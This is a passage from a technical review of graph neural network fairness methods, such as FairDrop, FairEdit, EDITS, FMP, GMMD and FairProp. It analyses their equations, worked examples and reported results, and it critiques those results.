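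Neither Lin and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues specify which neighbours the network should use after training. If it samples again, the same person can get different decisions. In the worked example, a classifier that requires a value above 4.4 would accept node $i$ when BeMap draws a2 or a3, which happens 40% of the time, and reject it otherwise. If the network uses all neighbours, node $i$ has the value 5.4 and is always accepted, but the neighbourhood is no longer balanced and the gap between the group means returns.

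Averaging over many samples would avoid both problems. For a single linear layer, the result approaches a weighted average with fixed weights, here 25% each for $i$, b1 and b2, with the remaining 25% divided among a1 to a4 according to their balance scores. At prediction time, the network could use those weights directly instead of sampling.

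## Removing and adding edges

Edge modification deletes edges within groups, adds edges between them, or does both. Some methods edit the graph once before training, and others make a new edited copy for every epoch. Any backbone can then aggregate over the edited graph as usual.

### What deletion can achieve

Deleting all five same-group edges from the six-node graph leaves only the edge between nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 have no neighbours left and keep their old values, while nodes 3 and 4 both move to 5. The gap between the group means is then 4.0, compared with 4.33 after plain averaging and 3.56 with equal group weights. Deletion can't give a user information from the other group if they have no neighbours there, as is the case for most users in Pokec-z.

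Averaging over fewer people can still make their group harder to infer from the average, as with BeMap's smaller samples. But in the earlier example with group means of +0.1 and −0.1, deleting every edge would only reduce ΔSP to 8.0 points, the level the features alone produce, and the graph would no longer improve accuracy.

### Dropping same-group edges at random

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, keep each edge with a probability that depends only on whether it crosses between groups:

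$$P(\text{keep } ij) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 + \delta & \text{if } s_i \neq s_j \\ \tfrac12 - \delta & \text{if } s_i = s_j \end{cases} \qquad 0 \le \delta \le \tfrac12 .$$

FairDrop's rule comes from randomised response, a survey technique that protects privacy by having people answer at random some of the time. FairDrop deletes half of all edges regardless of group when $\delta=0$, and every same-group edge but no others when $\delta=1/2$. It draws a new graph for each epoch and does not optimise an objective or use the labels.

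If $h$ is the share of same-group edges, FairDrop keeps equal numbers of same-group and different-group edges on average when $\delta = h - 1/2$, and it then keeps a fraction $2h(1-h)$ of all edges. On Pokec-z, where $h$ is 95.5%, this would delete 91% of the edges and leave the average user with about two neighbours instead of 26. Spinelli and colleagues used $\delta=0.25$ in their main experiments, which on Pokec-z would delete 73% of the edges and lower the same-group share only to 88%.

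FairDrop was tested on link prediction, where the usual fairness goal is dyadic fairness. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) explains that under dyadic fairness, a predicted link shouldn't depend on whether the two people share a sensitive attribute. FairDrop was compared mainly with FairAdj, which Li and colleagues published in 2021. FairAdj keeps the existing edges and learns new weights for them. According to *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), its training alternates between epochs that improve link prediction and epochs that improve dyadic fairness.

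The table gives AUC and the difference in predicted links between same-group and other-group pairs, both in points. The graphs are citation networks, and the sensitive attribute is a paper's topic, which is an odd choice because topic is a good reason to cite a paper.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 88.0 / 53.5 | 86.7 / 42.6 |
| GCN, unbiased dropping | 90.1 / 56.4 | 88.0 / 44.9 |
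| GCN, FairDrop | 90.1 / 52.9 | 88.4 / 42.6 |
| FairAdj, 5 fairness epochs | 83.0 / 40.7 | 86.7 / 39.2 |
| FairAdj, 20 fairness epochs | 79.0 / 32.3 | 82.5 / 31.0 |

The gap was two to four points smaller with FairDrop than with unbiased dropping, but about the same as with no dropping. On Cora, FairAdj's gap was 12 to 21 points smaller than FairDrop's and its AUC was 7 to 11 points lower, although Spinelli and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as close. FairDrop's clear advantage is speed. It trained on Cora in 2 seconds, while the two versions of FairAdj took 16 and 41 seconds.

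Spinelli and colleagues combined FairDrop with node2vec, the random-walk method that Fairwalk modifies, and found that it hid group membership better than Fairwalk did. On a co-authorship network, they trained a neural network to identify which of five continents an author worked in. Its balanced accuracy was 34% with FairDrop and 74% with Fairwalk, compared with 20% for random guessing. Link prediction was less accurate with FairDrop (88%) than with Fairwalk (94%).

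### Choosing edits by their effect on predictions

In *FairEdit*, Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022) both add and delete edges, arguing that a segregated graph may lack edges that would exist in a fairer society. They give the example of redlining, the practice of restricting loans and other services by neighbourhood in US cities, which left few connections between racial groups.

Loveland and colleagues' first method tries every possible change to a single edge and makes the one that gives the best counterfactual fairness, measured by how few predictions change when a person's sensitive attribute flips. It makes about ten such edits early in training. The Recidivism graph has 356 million ordered pairs of nodes to try, so even at a millisecond per test, a single edit would take four days. They still report results for this graph, which suggests they searched fewer edges than the published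 algorithm describes.

FairEdit replaces the search with a gradient. It randomly proposes edges to add between groups and edges to delete within them, which gives an altered graph $G^*$, and compares the network's predictions $M$ on the two graphs:

$$L = \lVert M(G) - M(G^*) \rVert_1 .$$

FairEdit uses the gradient of $L$ with respect to each proposed edge to estimate how strongly that edge affects the predictions, then makes the edit with the largest gradient. Each round of scoring takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but storing the proposed edges can take memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes, which is up to 4.6 billion entries for Pokec-z.

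A large gradient means that an edit changes many predictions, or changes some of them a lot. The change may still be unfair, because $L$ contains neither group membership nor labels. FairEdit therefore depends on the assumption that adding edges between groups and deleting edges within them always helps.

In Loveland and colleagues' tests with three backbones on German, Recidivism and Credit, FairEdit reduced ΔSP in six of the nine combinations, by at most 2.1 points. It increased ΔSP in the other three, by as much as 10.2 points for APPNP on German. Small effects are unsurprising when the method changes about ten edges in a graph of 321,308. The much larger reduction reported for the exhaustive search with GCN on Recidivism, from 9.9 points to 0.4, is probably a copying error, because that row matches the one for GraphSAGE almost exactly on all five measures.

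### Repairing edges and features together

*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) modifies the features as well as the edges, before training and without using labels or a particular backbone. The paper shows that edges can introduce bias even when the features look fair. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, a feature has the same distribution among men and women, but the men with the highest values form one tight community and the women with the lowest values form another. Averaging over neighbours then creates a difference between the groups.

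EDITS therefore compares the groups both before and after averaging. For each feature $m$, let $P_{0,m}$ and $P_{1,m}$ be the two groups' distributions of the list $(x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(H)})$, which holds a person's original value and their values after one to $H$ rounds of averaging. EDITS minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Wass}\big(P_{0,m},\,P_{1,m}\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of features and Wass is the Wasserstein distance. A small neural network estimates this distance. EDITS alternates between training that network, multiplying each feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and adjusting the entries of the adjacency matrix. Penalties discourage large departures from the original data. At the end, EDITS deletes the features with the smallest weights and adds or deletes an edge wherever the matrix entry has changed enough.

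The feature weights can improve this objective without making the groups harder to separate. Halving a feature halves both the distance between the groups and the spread within them, and the backbone can undo the change by doubling its own weights. Deleting a feature, however, removes information.

EDITS reduced ΔSP in all 18 combinations of three GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN) and six graphs. With GCN, ΔSP fell from 43.1 to 2.0 points on German, from 5.7 to 2.7 on Pokec-z and from 12.9 to 9.1 on Credit. The largest loss of AUC was 3.5 points. The drops in ΔSP on Pokec-z and Credit were 52% and 29%, while Dong and colleagues' measure of bias after averaging fell by 10% and 47%. The sizes of the reductions therefore don't match, although Dong and colleagues take the results as confirmation of their bias measures.

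EDITS needs a lot of memory on large graphs because the adjacency matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, or 900 million entries for Credit. This is consistent with the memory failures that Cong and colleagues reported.

### Adding neighbours until the groups are equal

*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) presents FairNeigh, which balances each neighbourhood separately. In the exact version, a node gets $n_{\max}-n_s$ new neighbours from each group $s$, where $n_s$ is the number of its current neighbours in that group and $n_{\max}$ is the number in the largest group. The new neighbours can come from anywhere in the graph, so the method also works for people with no neighbours from other groups. On Pokec-z, it would add at least 91% more neighbours, so nearly half of the neighbourhood average would come from people with no recorded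 tie to the user.

Such edges can mislead the classifier. In the earlier 19-to-1 neighbourhood, where everyone had the same label, a classifier using a plain average was right 91% of the time. Adding 18 people from the other group would balance the neighbourhood. Accuracy rises to 97% if all the new people share the existing label, which is what FairSample's edge-adding rule aims for, but falls to 83% if half of them do and to 54% if none do.

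To avoid irrelevant neighbours, Chen and colleagues' version for link prediction draws neighbours from within two hops, giving preference to people who share many neighbours with the node. It also relaxes the goal by requiring only the two most common groups in a neighbourhood to be equal in size. However, it does not help someone whose whole two-hop neighbourhood belongs to one group.

FairNeigh then thins the new neighbourhood in three random steps:

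- It keeps a new same-group neighbour with probability $\alpha$ and a new other-group neighbour with probability $1-\alpha$.
- It keeps an original neighbour with probability $\beta$ and a new one with probability $1-\beta$.
- It keeps an other-group neighbour with probability $\delta$ and a same-group neighbour with probability $1-\delta$.

These steps can undo the balancing. Suppose a node has 18 same-group neighbours and one from the other group, and FairNeigh adds 17 more from the other group. Chen and colleagues found the best accuracy at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.9$, with $\delta$ fixed at 0.25. At those values, the node has an expected 12.2 same-group and 0.4 other-group neighbours, so the other group's share falls from the original 5.3% to 3.5%. In their fairest setting, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.3, the other group's share is 35%.

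FairNeigh's results depended on whether the graph had input features. On four graphs without features, it had a smaller dyadic parity gap and a higher AUC than plain GCN. On Cora and Citeseer with features, it raised AUC by about five or six points, but it also raised the parity gap from 37.0 to 40.9 points on Cora and from 37.0 to 38.8 on Citeseer. FairDrop's gaps were larger still, at 43.2 on Cora and 44.2 on Citeseer. Part of FairNeigh's gain in AUC may have little to do with fairness, because it treats the added edges as real links during training, and Chen and colleagues note that many of them probably are real links from the test set.

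### Filtering edges near hubs and triangles

SF-GNN, by Lu and colleagues, weakens or drops only some of the same-group edges. It marks an edge if the two people belong to the same group and the edge also touches a hub or closes a triangle:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\cdot \max(U_{ij},\,T_{ij}) .$$

$U_{ij}$ is 1 if either person's degree is at or above a chosen quantile, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the two have a neighbour in common. The reasoning is that hubs spread the same information to many people, and that in tightly connected circles it keeps returning to the people it came from. During message passing, the weight of each marked edge is

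$$\alpha_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \gamma & \text{with probability } 1-p , \end{cases}$$

and all other edges have weight 1. The training loss also includes a parity penalty like FairSample's, whose weight rises from zero to its full value over the first 100 epochs. SF-GNN marks the edges once before training, and finding the triangles is the main extra cost. The marking takes no account of the labels, and Lu and colleagues' experiments were light enough to run on an ordinary processor.

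The hub condition excludes few edges. Lu and colleagues tried quantiles of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so around half of all people count as hubs, and most edges touch at least one hub. In the six-node graph, SF-GNN would mark all five same-group edges at any of these quantiles.

The filter is also mild. Lu and colleagues tried $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9, so a marked edge keeps between 49% and 81% of its weight on average. Even if SF-GNN marked every same-group edge in Pokec-n, the same-group share of the total weight would fall only from 95.7% to between 92% and 95%. They say that SF-GNN doesn't need the sensitive attribute after training, so it presumably makes its predictions on the unfiltered graph.

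SF-GNN was tested on NBA, German, Credit, Pokec-n and Income, a graph of 14,821 people from US census data with race as the sensitive attribute. It had a smaller ΔSP and higher accuracy than GCN on all five. On Income, for example, ΔSP fell from 14.7 to 3.4 points and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Its ΔEO was larger than GCN's on German and Pokec-n. On Credit, six of the seven other fairness methods had a smaller ΔSP than SF-GNN.

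### What the filter contributes

Lu and colleagues conclude from their ablation study, which removes or replaces one component at a time, that targeted filtering is valuable. The table gives ΔSP in points, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations for the full method. In the last column, SF-GNN filters the same number of edges, chosen at random.

| Graph | Full method | No penalty | No filter | All same-group edges | Random edges |
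|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.29 ± 2.16 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| German | 3.12 ± 3.11 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 2.12 |
| Credit | 1.48 ± 1.27 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Income | 3.38 ± 1.46 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Pokec-n | 1.11 ± 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.06 |

Random filtering had a smaller ΔSP than targeted filtering on four of the five graphs. These results don't support targeting, but all four differences are smaller than the full method's standard deviation, so they don't show that random filtering is better either. Targeted filtering was slightly more accurate on all five graphs, by at most half a point, and had a smaller ΔEO on three.

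This is also a weak test of targeting, because in a graph as segregated as Pokec-n, a random selection also consists almost entirely of same-group edges. The comparison with no filter is more informative. In that comparison, ΔSP was smaller without the filter on German, Credit and Income.

The penalty matters much more. Without it, ΔSP rose to 21.8 points on Income and 8.9 on Credit, both higher than plain GCN's in the main experiment. On Pokec-n, however, ΔSP was lowest when Lu and colleagues removed the penalty. The penalty equalises the groups' average probabilities, while ΔSP compares their yes-or-no predictions, so the gap in one can shrink while the gap in the other grows.

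The strongest evidence for targeting comes from NBA, where it gave a ΔSP of 2.3 points, compared with 7.4 for random filtering and 9.2 for no filtering. But the NBA graph is so dense that almost every same-group edge closes a triangle, so the full filter should mark nearly the same edges as a filter for all same-group edges, which gave 4.4 points. A filter for same-group edges that touch a hub should also mark most of these edges, and it gave 8.8. Such different results from similar filters suggest that much of the variation on NBA is noise. Raising the penalty's weight from its middle to its highest value also increased ΔSP on NBA from 6.4 to 9.3 points, although the penalty is meant to reduce it.

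### When predicted links become real ones

A link predictor that recommends new contacts also adds edges, and a later model may learn from them. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process with 300 people in three groups. At first, links form according to fixed group preferences, popularity and similarity in traits unrelated to group. A link predictor then learns from this network and recommends three contacts to each active person at every step. Perez and colleagues either leave the predictor unchanged or retrain it halfway through.

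They describe the network with a Hawkes process, in which each new link temporarily makes further links of the same kind more likely. If links between two groups have a baseline rate $\mu$, a reinforcement strength $\alpha$ and a decay rate $\beta$, their rate settles at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mu}{1-\alpha/\beta} .$$

With $\mu=\beta=1$, for example, a reinforcement of 0.6 gives a rate of 2.5, and a reinforcement of 0.4 gives 1.67. The measure of homophily is the within-group share of the total rate. Unlike the share of all links ever formed, it responds quickly when a new model changes people's behaviour.

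The next table shows this share and the dyadic parity gap, averaged over ten runs. UGE and DeBayes learn representations that reveal less about group membership.

| Model | Within-group share, fixed model | Within-group share, retrained | Parity gap, fixed model | Parity gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Node2vec | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CrossWalk | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
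| UGE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeBayes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| FairDrop | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining GCN increased homophily, which Perez and colleagues attribute to the lack of a fairness constraint. The other models don't fit this explanation well. Homophily increased even more with CrossWalk, a fairness method, and barely changed with node2vec, which has no fairness constraint.

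The CrossWalk figures are doubtful. In separate estimates of $\alpha$, CrossWalk reinforced links within and between groups almost equally, while UGE favoured links within groups about as strongly as GCN did. Perez and colleagues may have swapped the two methods' labels in one place. Either way, one of the two fairness methods behaved much like GCN.

FairDrop and DeBayes kept homophily lowest after retraining, but FairDrop also reinforced links between groups. Perez and colleagues warn that such links could eventually multiply without limit. In their model, this requires $\alpha$ to reach $\beta$. With $\beta$ set to 1, their largest estimate of $\alpha$ after retraining began was 0.53 for FairDrop and 0.69 for GCN.

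## Propagation rules derived from a fairness objective

Reweighting, sampling and edge editing change which neighbours a node averages over and how much each one counts. The update rule itself can also change. Ordinary message passing minimises an objective that is small when representations stay close to their starting values and vary little along edges. Adding a fairness term to that objective produces a new update rule that depends on the groups as a whole as well as on each node's neighbours. It can therefore affect people with no neighbours from the other group, whom reweighting can't help.

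### Ordinary propagation as gradient descent

APPNP works in two stages. A network that ignores edges turns each node's features into a starting representation, and these representations form the rows of a matrix $H^{(0)}$. Propagation then repeats the step

$$H^{(t+1)} = (1-\gamma)\,S H^{(t)} + \gamma H^{(0)} ,$$

where $S$ holds GCN's symmetric weights and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the starting representation that each step mixes back in.

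The same rule follows from the objective

$$f(H) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|H-H^{(0)}\|^2 + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H^\top (I-S) H\big) .$$

The first term grows as representations move away from their starting values. The second measures how much they differ along edges, because

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(H^\top (I-S) H\big) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \Big\| \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} - \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}} \Big\|^2 .$$

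Gradient descent lowers a function by moving repeatedly against its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Here the gradient is

$$\nabla f(H) = \gamma\,(H-H^{(0)}) + (1-\gamma)(H-SH) = H - (1-\gamma)SH - \gamma H^{(0)} .$$

Subtracting the gradient from $H$ gives $(1-\gamma)SH + \gamma H^{(0)}$, which is APPNP's update, so each propagation step is one step of gradient descent with step size 1. Jiang and colleagues, drawing on 2021 work by Ma and colleagues, explain that a GCN layer's averaging is one such step on the smoothness term alone.

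Nothing in this objective concerns groups. If one round of averaging multiplies the gap between the group means by $c$, repeated APPNP steps settle at a gap of

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-(1-\gamma)\,c}$$

times the original. For region in Pokec-z, where $c$ is about 0.91, and with $\gamma=0.1$, that is 55%. APPNP therefore keeps over half of the gap while averaging away much of the variation between individuals.

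### FMP and the gap in predicted probabilities

FMP, short for fair message passing, is Jiang and colleagues' method. It propagates one score per class for each node and adds a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. In the notation above, its objective is

$$\min_H \; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H^\top (I-S) H\big) + \frac12\,\|H-H^{(0)}\|^2 + \lambda_f\,\big\|\Delta_s\,\mathrm{softmax}(H)\big\|_1 .$$

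The row vector $\Delta_s$ contains $1/N_A$ for each member of group A and $-1/N_B$ for each member of group B, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the group sizes. Multiplying it by the probabilities gives the difference between the group averages for each class, and the norm adds up the absolute values of these differences.

The absolute values make the penalty hard to minimise directly, because they have a kink at zero. FMP replaces them with a maximum, using the fact that

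$$\lambda_f\,|g| = \max_{|u|\le\lambda_f} u\,g .$$

The problem becomes a min-max problem, in which $H$ makes the objective small while $u$ makes it large. The variable $u$ works like a price on the gap, which rises for as long as the gap persists and stops at $\lambda_f$. With $\gamma = 1/(1+\lambda_s)$ and $\beta = 1/(2\gamma)$, one round consists of five steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
Z &= \gamma H^{(0)} + (1-\gamma)\,S H && \text{ordinary propagation}\\
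\bar H &= Z - \gamma\,G(u) && \text{trial correction at the old price}\\
\bar u &= u + \beta\,\Delta_s\,\mathrm{softmax}(\bar H) && \text{raise the price by the remaining gap}\\
u &\leftarrow \bar u \text{, limited to } [-\lambda_f, \lambda_f] && \text{cap the price}\\
H &\leftarrow Z - \gamma\,G(u) && \text{correction at the new price}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $G(u)$ is the gradient of $\Delta_s\,\mathrm{softmax}(H)\,u^\top$ with respect to $H$. With two classes, its entry for node $i$'s positive score is

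$$(\Delta_s)_i\,(u_1-u_0)\,p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the node's predicted probability. The correction lowers the scores of the group with the higher average and raises those of the other. It is 25 times as large for someone with a probability of 50% as for someone at 99%, so FMP mostly moves people whose predictions are uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues say that this procedure is guaranteed to converge. Kariotakis and Konar object that the softmax makes the fairness term non-convex, so it can have several low points and the procedure may not reach the lowest. Their objection is sound, because FMP adapts an algorithm designed for convex problems.

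The correction also seems too weak to matter on large graphs. The penalty compares averages, so its gradient for any one person is divided by the size of their group, while the other two terms are sums over people and edges. Suppose $u$ starts at zero and the gap stays at 5 points for ten rounds on the full Pokec-z graph. By the published formulas, the corrections would change the log-odds of a positive prediction by less than 0.0001 in total, even in the smaller region. Raising $\lambda_f$ wouldn't help, because it only limits how high $u$ can go. Unless the code scales the correction differently, the fairness term probably had almost no effect on the predictions for Pokec-z.

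FMP nevertheless had the smallest ΔSP in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP, averaged over five runs. The sensitive attribute on Pokec is region. The "direct gradient" column is for a network that follows the gradient of the objective without the min-max step.

| Graph | No edges | APPNP | Direct gradient | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.5 / 1.6 | 66.9 / 3.9 | 70.4 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 0.8 |
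| Pokec-n | 72.5 / 1.5 | 69.8 / 2.0 | 72.4 / 1.5 | 72.2 / 0.7 |
| NBA | 65.6 / 22.4 | 63.8 / 26.5 | 72.7 / 26.5 | 73.3 / 18.9 |

On the two Pokec graphs, FMP was about as accurate as the network without edges, and its ΔSP was smaller by less than one point, which is within the edgeless network's variation between runs. On NBA, FMP was much more accurate than the edgeless network, but so was the direct gradient version, and FMP still had a gap of 19 points. The paper states that FMP had the smallest ΔEO on every graph, but its own results show a smaller ΔEO for JKNet on Pokec-n (0.7 points, compared with 1.5 for FMP). JKNet was far less accurate, however. Later papers report less favourable scores for FMP.

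### GMMD and the distance between distributions

Two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways. GMMD, by Zhu and colleagues, therefore penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares whole distributions. It starts from a similarity score for each pair of nodes,

$$k_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2\big),$$

which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is the average similarity within group A, plus the average within group B, minus twice the average between the groups. If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

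Taking one gradient step on the combined objective gives the update

$$h_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\sum_j S_{ij}h_j + \gamma h_i^{(0)} + 4\gamma\lambda_f\alpha\left[\,\sum_{s_j\ne s_i}\frac{k_{ij}}{N_A N_B}(h_j-h_i) \;-\; \sum_{s_j=s_i}\frac{k_{ij}}{N_{s_i}^2}(h_j-h_i)\right],$$

where $N_{s_i}$ is the size of $i$'s own group. The first two terms are APPNP's. The bracket moves each node towards members of the other group and away from members of its own. Zhu and colleagues describe this as adding other-group representations and subtracting same-group ones. Both sums cover the whole graph, so edges play no part in them.

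Because of the similarity weights, a node moves mostly towards nodes in the other group that already resemble it. On Credit and Recidivism, pairs of nodes from different groups tended to be more similar when they shared a label, which should help preserve accuracy. But the attraction weakens when the groups are far apart. With $\alpha=1$, a node three units away exerts about a thousandth of the pull of a node one unit away.

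Comparing every pair would also be slow, so GMMD samples the same number of people from each group in every training epoch and applies the correction only to them. As with FMP, the correction is divided by group size, which would make it weak on a large graph. Sampling may also avoid this problem if the weights use the sample size instead.

### GMMD-S and its fairness guarantee

GMMD-S is a simpler version that keeps the attraction between groups and drops the repulsion within them. The paper prints the weight for other-group nodes with a minus sign, which would push the groups apart, but its derivation gives a plus. The full version's fairness term, MMD, is zero whenever the groups have matching distributions, however spread out they are. The fairness term in GMMD-S is lowest when all nodes have the same representation, and only the rest of the objective prevents that.

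Zhu and colleagues justify GMMD-S with a theorem about the gap between the group means after two steps:

$$\|\mu_A'-\mu_B'\| \le \Big(3 - \Big(\frac{1}{N_A}+\frac{1}{N_B}\Big)\bar k\Big)\,C_3 + C_2 ,$$

where $\bar k$ is the average similarity between the groups. More similarity lowers the bound, and a second theorem connects the gap between the means to the difference in average predicted probability. They conclude that their method guarantees fairness.

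The bound is too loose to show that the gap shrinks. The constant $C_2$ contains the original gap between the means, and $C_3$ contains nearly three times that gap, so on a graph of any size the bound is about ten times the original gap or more. The similarity also barely affects the bound. On German, with about 310 people in one group and 690 in the other, raising $\bar k$ from 0 to 1 would lower the factor in front of $C_3$ from 3 to 2.995.

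### What GMMD achieved

The experimental results are better than the theorem. This table gives accuracy and ΔSP over five runs. The middle column is for a GCN trained with MMD as an ordinary penalty in the loss.

| Graph | GCN | FMP | MMD in the loss | GMMD | GMMD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73.4 / 35.2 | 72.5 / 6.5 | 70.0 / 7.6 | 72.3 / 2.1 | 71.9 / 0.9 |
| Credit | 73.7 / 12.9 | 75.8 / 5.2 | 76.1 / 2.3 | 78.1 / 1.6 | 78.1 / 2.3 |
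| Recidivism | 84.6 / 7.4 | 83.7 / 6.9 | 84.4 / 7.3 | 85.0 / 2.8 | 85.6 / 1.7 |

The most convincing results are on Recidivism. GMMD-S reduced ΔSP by almost six points and was slightly more accurate than GCN, while adding the same kind of penalty to the loss had no effect. Edges in this graph are almost independent of race, so the improvement can't come from correcting segregated neighbourhoods.

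GMMD evidently achieved its small gap on Credit by predicting the positive label for nearly everyone, which closes the gap between any two groups. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives found, and together with accuracy it determines how many people a model correctly labels negative. GMMD's accuracy of 78.1% and F1 of 87.6% imply that it correctly labelled only about 1% of people negative, compared with 14% for GCN. German shows a milder version of the same pattern. GMMD correctly labelled 4% of people negative there and GCN 11%, although about 30% are truly negative.

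The ablation on German also gives the fairness term less credit than the main table suggests.

| Version on German | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.4 | 35.2 ± 7.3 |
| GMMD without the fairness term | 74.4 | 6.1 ± 1.6 |
| GMMD without the smoothness term | 70.8 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| GMMD without either | 73.2 | 2.9 ± 1.5 |
| Full GMMD | 72.3 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

Replacing GCN with APPNP-style propagation accounts for 29 of the 33 points. The version without either term uses neither edges nor groups, yet it was more accurate than the full method and had nearly the same ΔSP. Much of GMMD's success on this graph comes from undoing harm that the edges caused.

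Zhu and colleagues also varied the weight of the smoothness term. More smoothing increased ΔSP on the more segregated German graph and reduced it on Recidivism, as the account of gap and spread predicts.

### FairProp and equal group means

A penalty only discourages a gap, and the network that produces the starting representations can learn to counteract it. FairProp, by Kariotakis and Konar, instead imposes a constraint that the groups' average representations must be equal. After every APPNP step, each node $v$ in group $k$ moves by the overall mean minus its group's mean:

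$$h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar h - \bar h_k .$$

Of all sets of representations with equal group means, this shift gives the one closest to the original, so it is a geometric projection. It has no weight to tune, works with any number of groups and takes little time compared with propagation. Training uses the usual task loss, and it can't restore a difference in means because the shift adapts to whatever the network produces.

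For example, four people form a ring, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. People 1, 2 and 3 are in group A, and person 4 is in group B. Everyone has two neighbours, so the symmetric weights give a plain average over each person and those neighbours. With $\gamma=0.5$, one step of FairProp goes as follows.

| Node | Group | Start | Neighbourhood average | After the APPNP step | Shift | After projection |
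|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | −1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | −1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | +3 | 5.5 |

After the APPNP step, the mean is 6.5 in group A, 2.5 in group B and 5.5 overall. The projection moves both group means to 5.5. Node 4 moves three times as far as each of the other nodes because its group is a third the size of theirs.

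The projection equalises the group means but does not balance neighbourhoods. Node 2 still averages over group A alone, and it receives information about group B only through that group's effect on a mean. Balancing neighbourhoods closes only the expected gap, while the projection removes a gap in the means whatever its cause. However, the projection requires everyone's group membership, including when the model makes predictions.

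The constraint can also be relaxed to allow a gap of up to $\delta$ in each feature. Nodes keep their values if the gap is already within this tolerance. Otherwise, their values shift just enough to reduce the gap to $\delta$. In the example, a tolerance of 1 would shift group A by −0.75 and group B by +2.25, leaving means of 5.75 and 4.75. The shifts can be computed with a single formula for two groups but require an iterative method for more.

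### Projecting at every step or only once

A single projection after the last step would also make the means equal. The result would be different, because projecting once finds the closest point to APPNP's output, while projecting at every step minimises APPNP's original objective among all representations with equal means. For one feature and two groups, let $y$ be APPNP's settled output, $g$ the gap between its group means, and $a$ the vector with $1/N_A$ for members of A and $-1/N_B$ for members of B. The two solutions are

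$$x_{\text{once}} = y - \frac{a}{a^\top a}\,g, \qquad x_{\text{every step}} = y - \frac{Q^{-1}a}{a^\top Q^{-1}a}\,g, \qquad Q = I-(1-\gamma)S .$$

The matrix $Q^{-1}$ spreads the correction along the edges. In the ring of four, repeating the steps until the values settle gives the following.

| Node | Group | APPNP | Projected once | Projected at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.69 |
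| 2 | A | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.92 |
| 3 | A | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.89 |
| 4 | B | 2.8 | 5.5 | 5.50 |

A single projection lowers every node in group A by 0.9. Projecting at every step lowers node 2, which has no neighbour from group B, by 1.28 and the group's other two nodes by only 0.71. The spread within group A falls from a standard deviation of 1.47 to 1.24. Kariotakis and Konar found the same pattern on a simulated graph with 40 nodes in one group and 240 in the other.

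They criticise the single projection for putting nearly all the burden on the minority, which has to move much further. But node 4 moves by 2.7 under both methods. In any graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, each group's average shift is the same whether the projection happens once or at every step, so FairProp changes how the shift is distributed within a group but doesn't reduce the smaller group's average.

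For a two-class model, projecting once is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off for a positive prediction. This makes it a natural baseline, and it takes very little compute because it can be applied to a network that has already been trained.

Unlike FMP, FairProp is guaranteed to converge, because its objective and constraint are both convex. Each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $1-\gamma$. The experiments used ten steps, usually with $\gamma=0.1$, so up to 35% of the original distance could remain. Stopping early affects only smoothness and closeness to the starting representations, because the group means are equal after every step.

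### When the spread within groups matters

In the theory behind BeMap, a *small* within-group spread counts as bias. In FairProp's theory, a *large* spread is a source of bias. For two classes, if the group means differ by at most $\delta$ and a final layer with matrix $W$ turns the representations into scores, Kariotakis and Konar prove that

$$|\bar p_A-\bar p_B| \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(\|W\|\,\delta + 2\max_k\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\Big),$$

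where $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the groups' average predicted probabilities and $C_k$ is the covariance matrix of group $k$, which measures its spread. Projection sets $\delta$ to zero, but the second term remains.

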